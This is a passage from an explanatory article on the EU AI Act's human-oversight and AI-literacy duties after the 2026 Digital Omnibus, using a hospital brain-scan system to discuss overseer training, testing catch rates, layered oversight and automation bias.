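- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

The provider can build these measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system and normally keep its logs for at least six months.

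Article 4 applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. It concerns the AI literacy of their staff and of others who operate or use AI on their behalf.

Article 4 and the first two items in the list clearly concern AI literacy rather than domain expertise. Article 26 does not specify whether "competence" means AI literacy, domain expertise or both. A radiologist with 20 years' experience is certainly competent in the sense of having domain expertise.

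These rules barely cover the collection of preference data. Article 14 applies to systems in use, so a lawyer who compares two answers for a developer is not an overseer under it. Article 4 might cover that lawyer, but only if rating answers counts as dealing with the "operation and use" of an AI system.

### What applies in December 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026. It weakened the literacy duty and postponed the rules on oversight.

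The original wording of the European Union's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024) required organisations to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of AI literacy. The amended text requires measures to "support the development" of AI literacy and adds that organisations need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The stated reasons are that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones. A summary by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, still describes the goal as a "sufficient level", but the new Article 4 no longer contains those words.

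| Provision | Original start | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, all AI systems | 2 February 2025 | In force, with the weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, Annex III systems (such as hiring) | 2 August 2026 | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, Annex I systems (such as medical devices) | 2 August 2027 | Start on 2 August 2028 |

Of the three articles, only Article 4 applies in December 2026. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, so deployers of high-risk systems will eventually need competent, trained overseers, regardless of changes to the general literacy duty.

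If a provider has sold at least one unit of a model before the start date, the oversight rules will not apply to that model unless its design changes significantly. A hospital could therefore buy an older model in 2029 and still be exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but it is unclear whether this includes systems in public hospitals.

The European Union's amending regulation also lets the Commission limit parts of Article 14 for medical devices where device law gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify these cases. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way.

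### A hospital that reads brain scans with AI

Suppose a hospital installs a newly released diagnostic system in October 2028. The system analyses CT scans of the head, marks regions that may show bleeding and gives a probability. It is a medical device that needs outside approval, so it is high-risk under European law. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example in its framework for human oversight.

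The vendor, as provider, would have to explain where the system performs poorly, perhaps on small bleeds or scans blurred by movement, and give radiologists a way to reject a result and to stop the system. The hospital would have to choose the overseers, train them and give them the authority to overrule the system. It would also have to tell affected workers and their representatives about the system before using it.

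If the hospital has reason to think the system may endanger patients even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the vendor and the regulator without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the vendor and then the regulator.

Much of what would determine whether this works is left to the hospital:

| Legal requirement | What the hospital still has to settle |
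|---|---|
| Overseers have the necessary competence and training | Whether an experienced radiologist needs a course on AI, and how long a course |
| Overseers can understand the system's limitations | How many of its known failures a radiologist should be able to recognise |
| Overseers can remain aware of automation bias | Whether a warning is enough, or radiologists should read each scan before they see the result |
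| Overseers can override any output | How much time they get, and whether frequent overriding counts against them |
| The hospital suspends a system that may be dangerous | How many errors are reason enough |

Official guidance fills only some of these gaps. European standards for high-risk systems are late, which was one reason for the postponement. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued a guideline on Article 14. In November 2026, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* still listed the required level of AI literacy in its compliance checklist as a question for organisations to answer.

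### Testing whether oversight works

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two ways an organisation can show compliance. One is a checklist, with items such as whether overseers have had adequate training and know that they tend to trust AI too much. A checklist takes little effort, but a hospital could satisfy both items with a single slide presentation. The other is to measure whether overseers catch the system's errors. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) similarly proposes assessing whether operators can supervise a system and intervene when necessary.

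Measurement is better evidence, but it takes a lot of work. Suppose the system is wrong on 5% of scans. A radiologist would have to read about 400 scans to encounter 20 errors. If the radiologist caught 14 of them, the best estimate of the catch rate would be 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. Narrowing that range to about 5 points either way would take more than 300 errors, or over 6,000 scans. The hospital could save time by planting errors in old scans with known diagnoses, though radiologists who know they are being tested may look harder than usual.

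The test also has to count correct results that the radiologist rejects. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, the task of telling a real warning sign from a false one. A standard measure of this ability is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects and F is the share of right outputs that the overseer rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and smaller shares become negative. A higher d′ means that the overseer is better at telling wrong outputs from right ones.

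In an invented example, a radiologist checks 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, before and after a talk on automation bias.

| | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the talk | 25 of 50 (50%) | 38 of 950 (4%) | 1.75 |
| After the talk | 30 of 50 (60%) | 76 of 950 (8%) | 1.66 |

The talk makes the radiologist more suspicious, so they catch more errors, but they are no better at telling good results from bad. A hospital might still accept 38 more unnecessary rejections to catch five more errors. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may reflect the same preference, since it mentions automation bias but not the opposite tendency to distrust a machine that is right.

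Regulators would find it hard to prove automation bias from a single case. A radiologist who accepts one wrong result may have trusted the system too much, or the scan may have been so difficult that they would have made the same mistake alone. Langer and colleagues point out that without a clear standard, an organisation could defend almost any oversight arrangement afterwards as the best one possible. They suggest starting with a checklist and testing people where its results are unclear.

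### Domain experts and oversight specialists

The hospital also has to decide what kind of person should oversee the system. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes domain experts, such as doctors and judges, from people trained to detect AI failures, who may know little about the subject. In its medical example, doctors judge individual outputs while people trained to detect failures monitor how the system is working overall.

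Gaube and colleagues develop this into three layers. In the hospital they would work roughly as follows:

- **Real-time oversight.** A radiologist checks the result for one patient and corrects it if necessary.
- **Systemic oversight.** A clinical safety officer or developer looks for patterns across many patients, and can have the system retrained or limited to certain groups.
- **Compliance oversight.** A compliance officer checks that the hospital and vendor meet their legal and contractual duties.

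One person can fill several of these roles. The radiologist is both a user of the system and its overseer, and can also report a suspicious pattern to the safety officer.

Dividing oversight helps mainly because some failures are visible only across many cases. Suppose the hospital replaces its scanner and the system begins to miss 10% of bleeds instead of 5%. A radiologist who sees 20 bleeds a month would see about two misses instead of one, and could easily put the difference down to chance. With records of 400 bleeds, even a safety officer who cannot read scans would see about 40 misses instead of 20, which is very unlikely to be chance.

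But the officer can count only recorded misses. If the radiologists overlook the same bleeds as the system, the records will look normal until patients return with symptoms. Systemic oversight therefore needs data on patient outcomes as well as the radiologists' corrections.

Dividing the work helps less when one person needs both kinds of knowledge to spot an error. If the system also drafted a report that cited a nonexistent earlier scan, the radiologist would have to suspect the error while reading, without the specialist there. A fixed step on the form, such as opening every earlier scan the report mentions, would help.

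Shared oversight can also leave each person assuming that someone else is checking. Gaube and colleagues found this risk between two official overseers when they applied their planning template to an example from hiring. They tried the template in four fields and found that it helped clarify responsibilities, but they did not measure whether divided oversight catches more errors.

The AI Act allows such a division but does not require it. Its only rule on the number of overseers applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face from a distance, where two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This guards against one person's mistake but does not ensure that either person knows how such systems fail.

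### Whether awareness is enough

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. Their main criticism is that it makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, when the deployer should have that responsibility instead or share it. The bias occurs at the deployer, where tiredness, workload and time pressure can contribute to it. They also see a considerable risk that providers will just add a notice telling overseers that the bias exists.

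A notice may change little, since even trained doctors followed wrong advice in the Pakistani trial. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of oversight and penalties, argues that the clause on awareness addresses automation bias but cannot prevent it.

Defenders of the law can reply that the Act requires more than awareness. It also requires that systems be designed so people can oversee them effectively, and that overseers have the authority to intervene. Authority is the weaker part of this reply, because the Pakistani doctors were already free to ignore ChatGPT, and that did not help those who failed to notice its errors. Authority matters more when someone has noticed a problem but fears the consequences of acting on it.

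A better answer is a design in which the radiologist records a first opinion before seeing the system's result. A vendor could hide the result until then, or specify that order in its instructions, which Article 26 would oblige hospitals to follow. But the Act does not require this design, and the critics will be right if regulators accept a notice instead. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that regulators should read Article 14 as demanding measures that actually reduce automation bias, and that the coming standards should refer to current research on it.

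Ditz and colleagues cite earlier research that sets four conditions for effective oversight: overseers need to understand the system, be able to change what it does, be in control of their own actions, and want to do the job properly. Articles 14 and 26 directly address the first two. For the other two, which an exhausted or bored radiologist may not meet, they only require the deployer to provide "necessary support".

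### What overseers asked for

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which boredom was a problem. Twelve students and researchers in psychology and computer science, all with grading experience, had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds for each.

Most overseers began by regrading every answer themselves. "I reverted to old habits of grading exams," one said. They found this inefficient, and some felt frustrated, bored or useless. Afterwards, they designed screens that would help them do the job differently. They wanted a clear explanation of their role, information about the AI's strengths and reasoning, work that made a difference to students, and contact with other overseers. Two groups left out the button for accepting each mark because it would encourage people to regrade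 everything.

All the groups preferred to check a selection of answers, such as those that got no marks or full marks, or those where a student had narrowly failed. Checking narrow fails makes sense because an error there harms a student most. Choosing the extreme marks assumes that the AI makes more mistakes there, which the workshops did not test. Some participants wanted to start with the answers the AI was least confident about, but in the experiment with GPT-5-mini, a model's confidence was a poor guide to which of its answers people could correct.

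Doing the task again can also be part of good oversight. Reading a scan before seeing the AI's result helps radiologists avoid deferring to it, but gives up much of the time the system might have saved. The hospital could require this for only a random sample of scans. Once the final diagnoses were known, it could count how often radiologists had been right at first and then switched to the system's wrong answer. That count would be much more direct evidence of automation bias than a record of who had attended the training.
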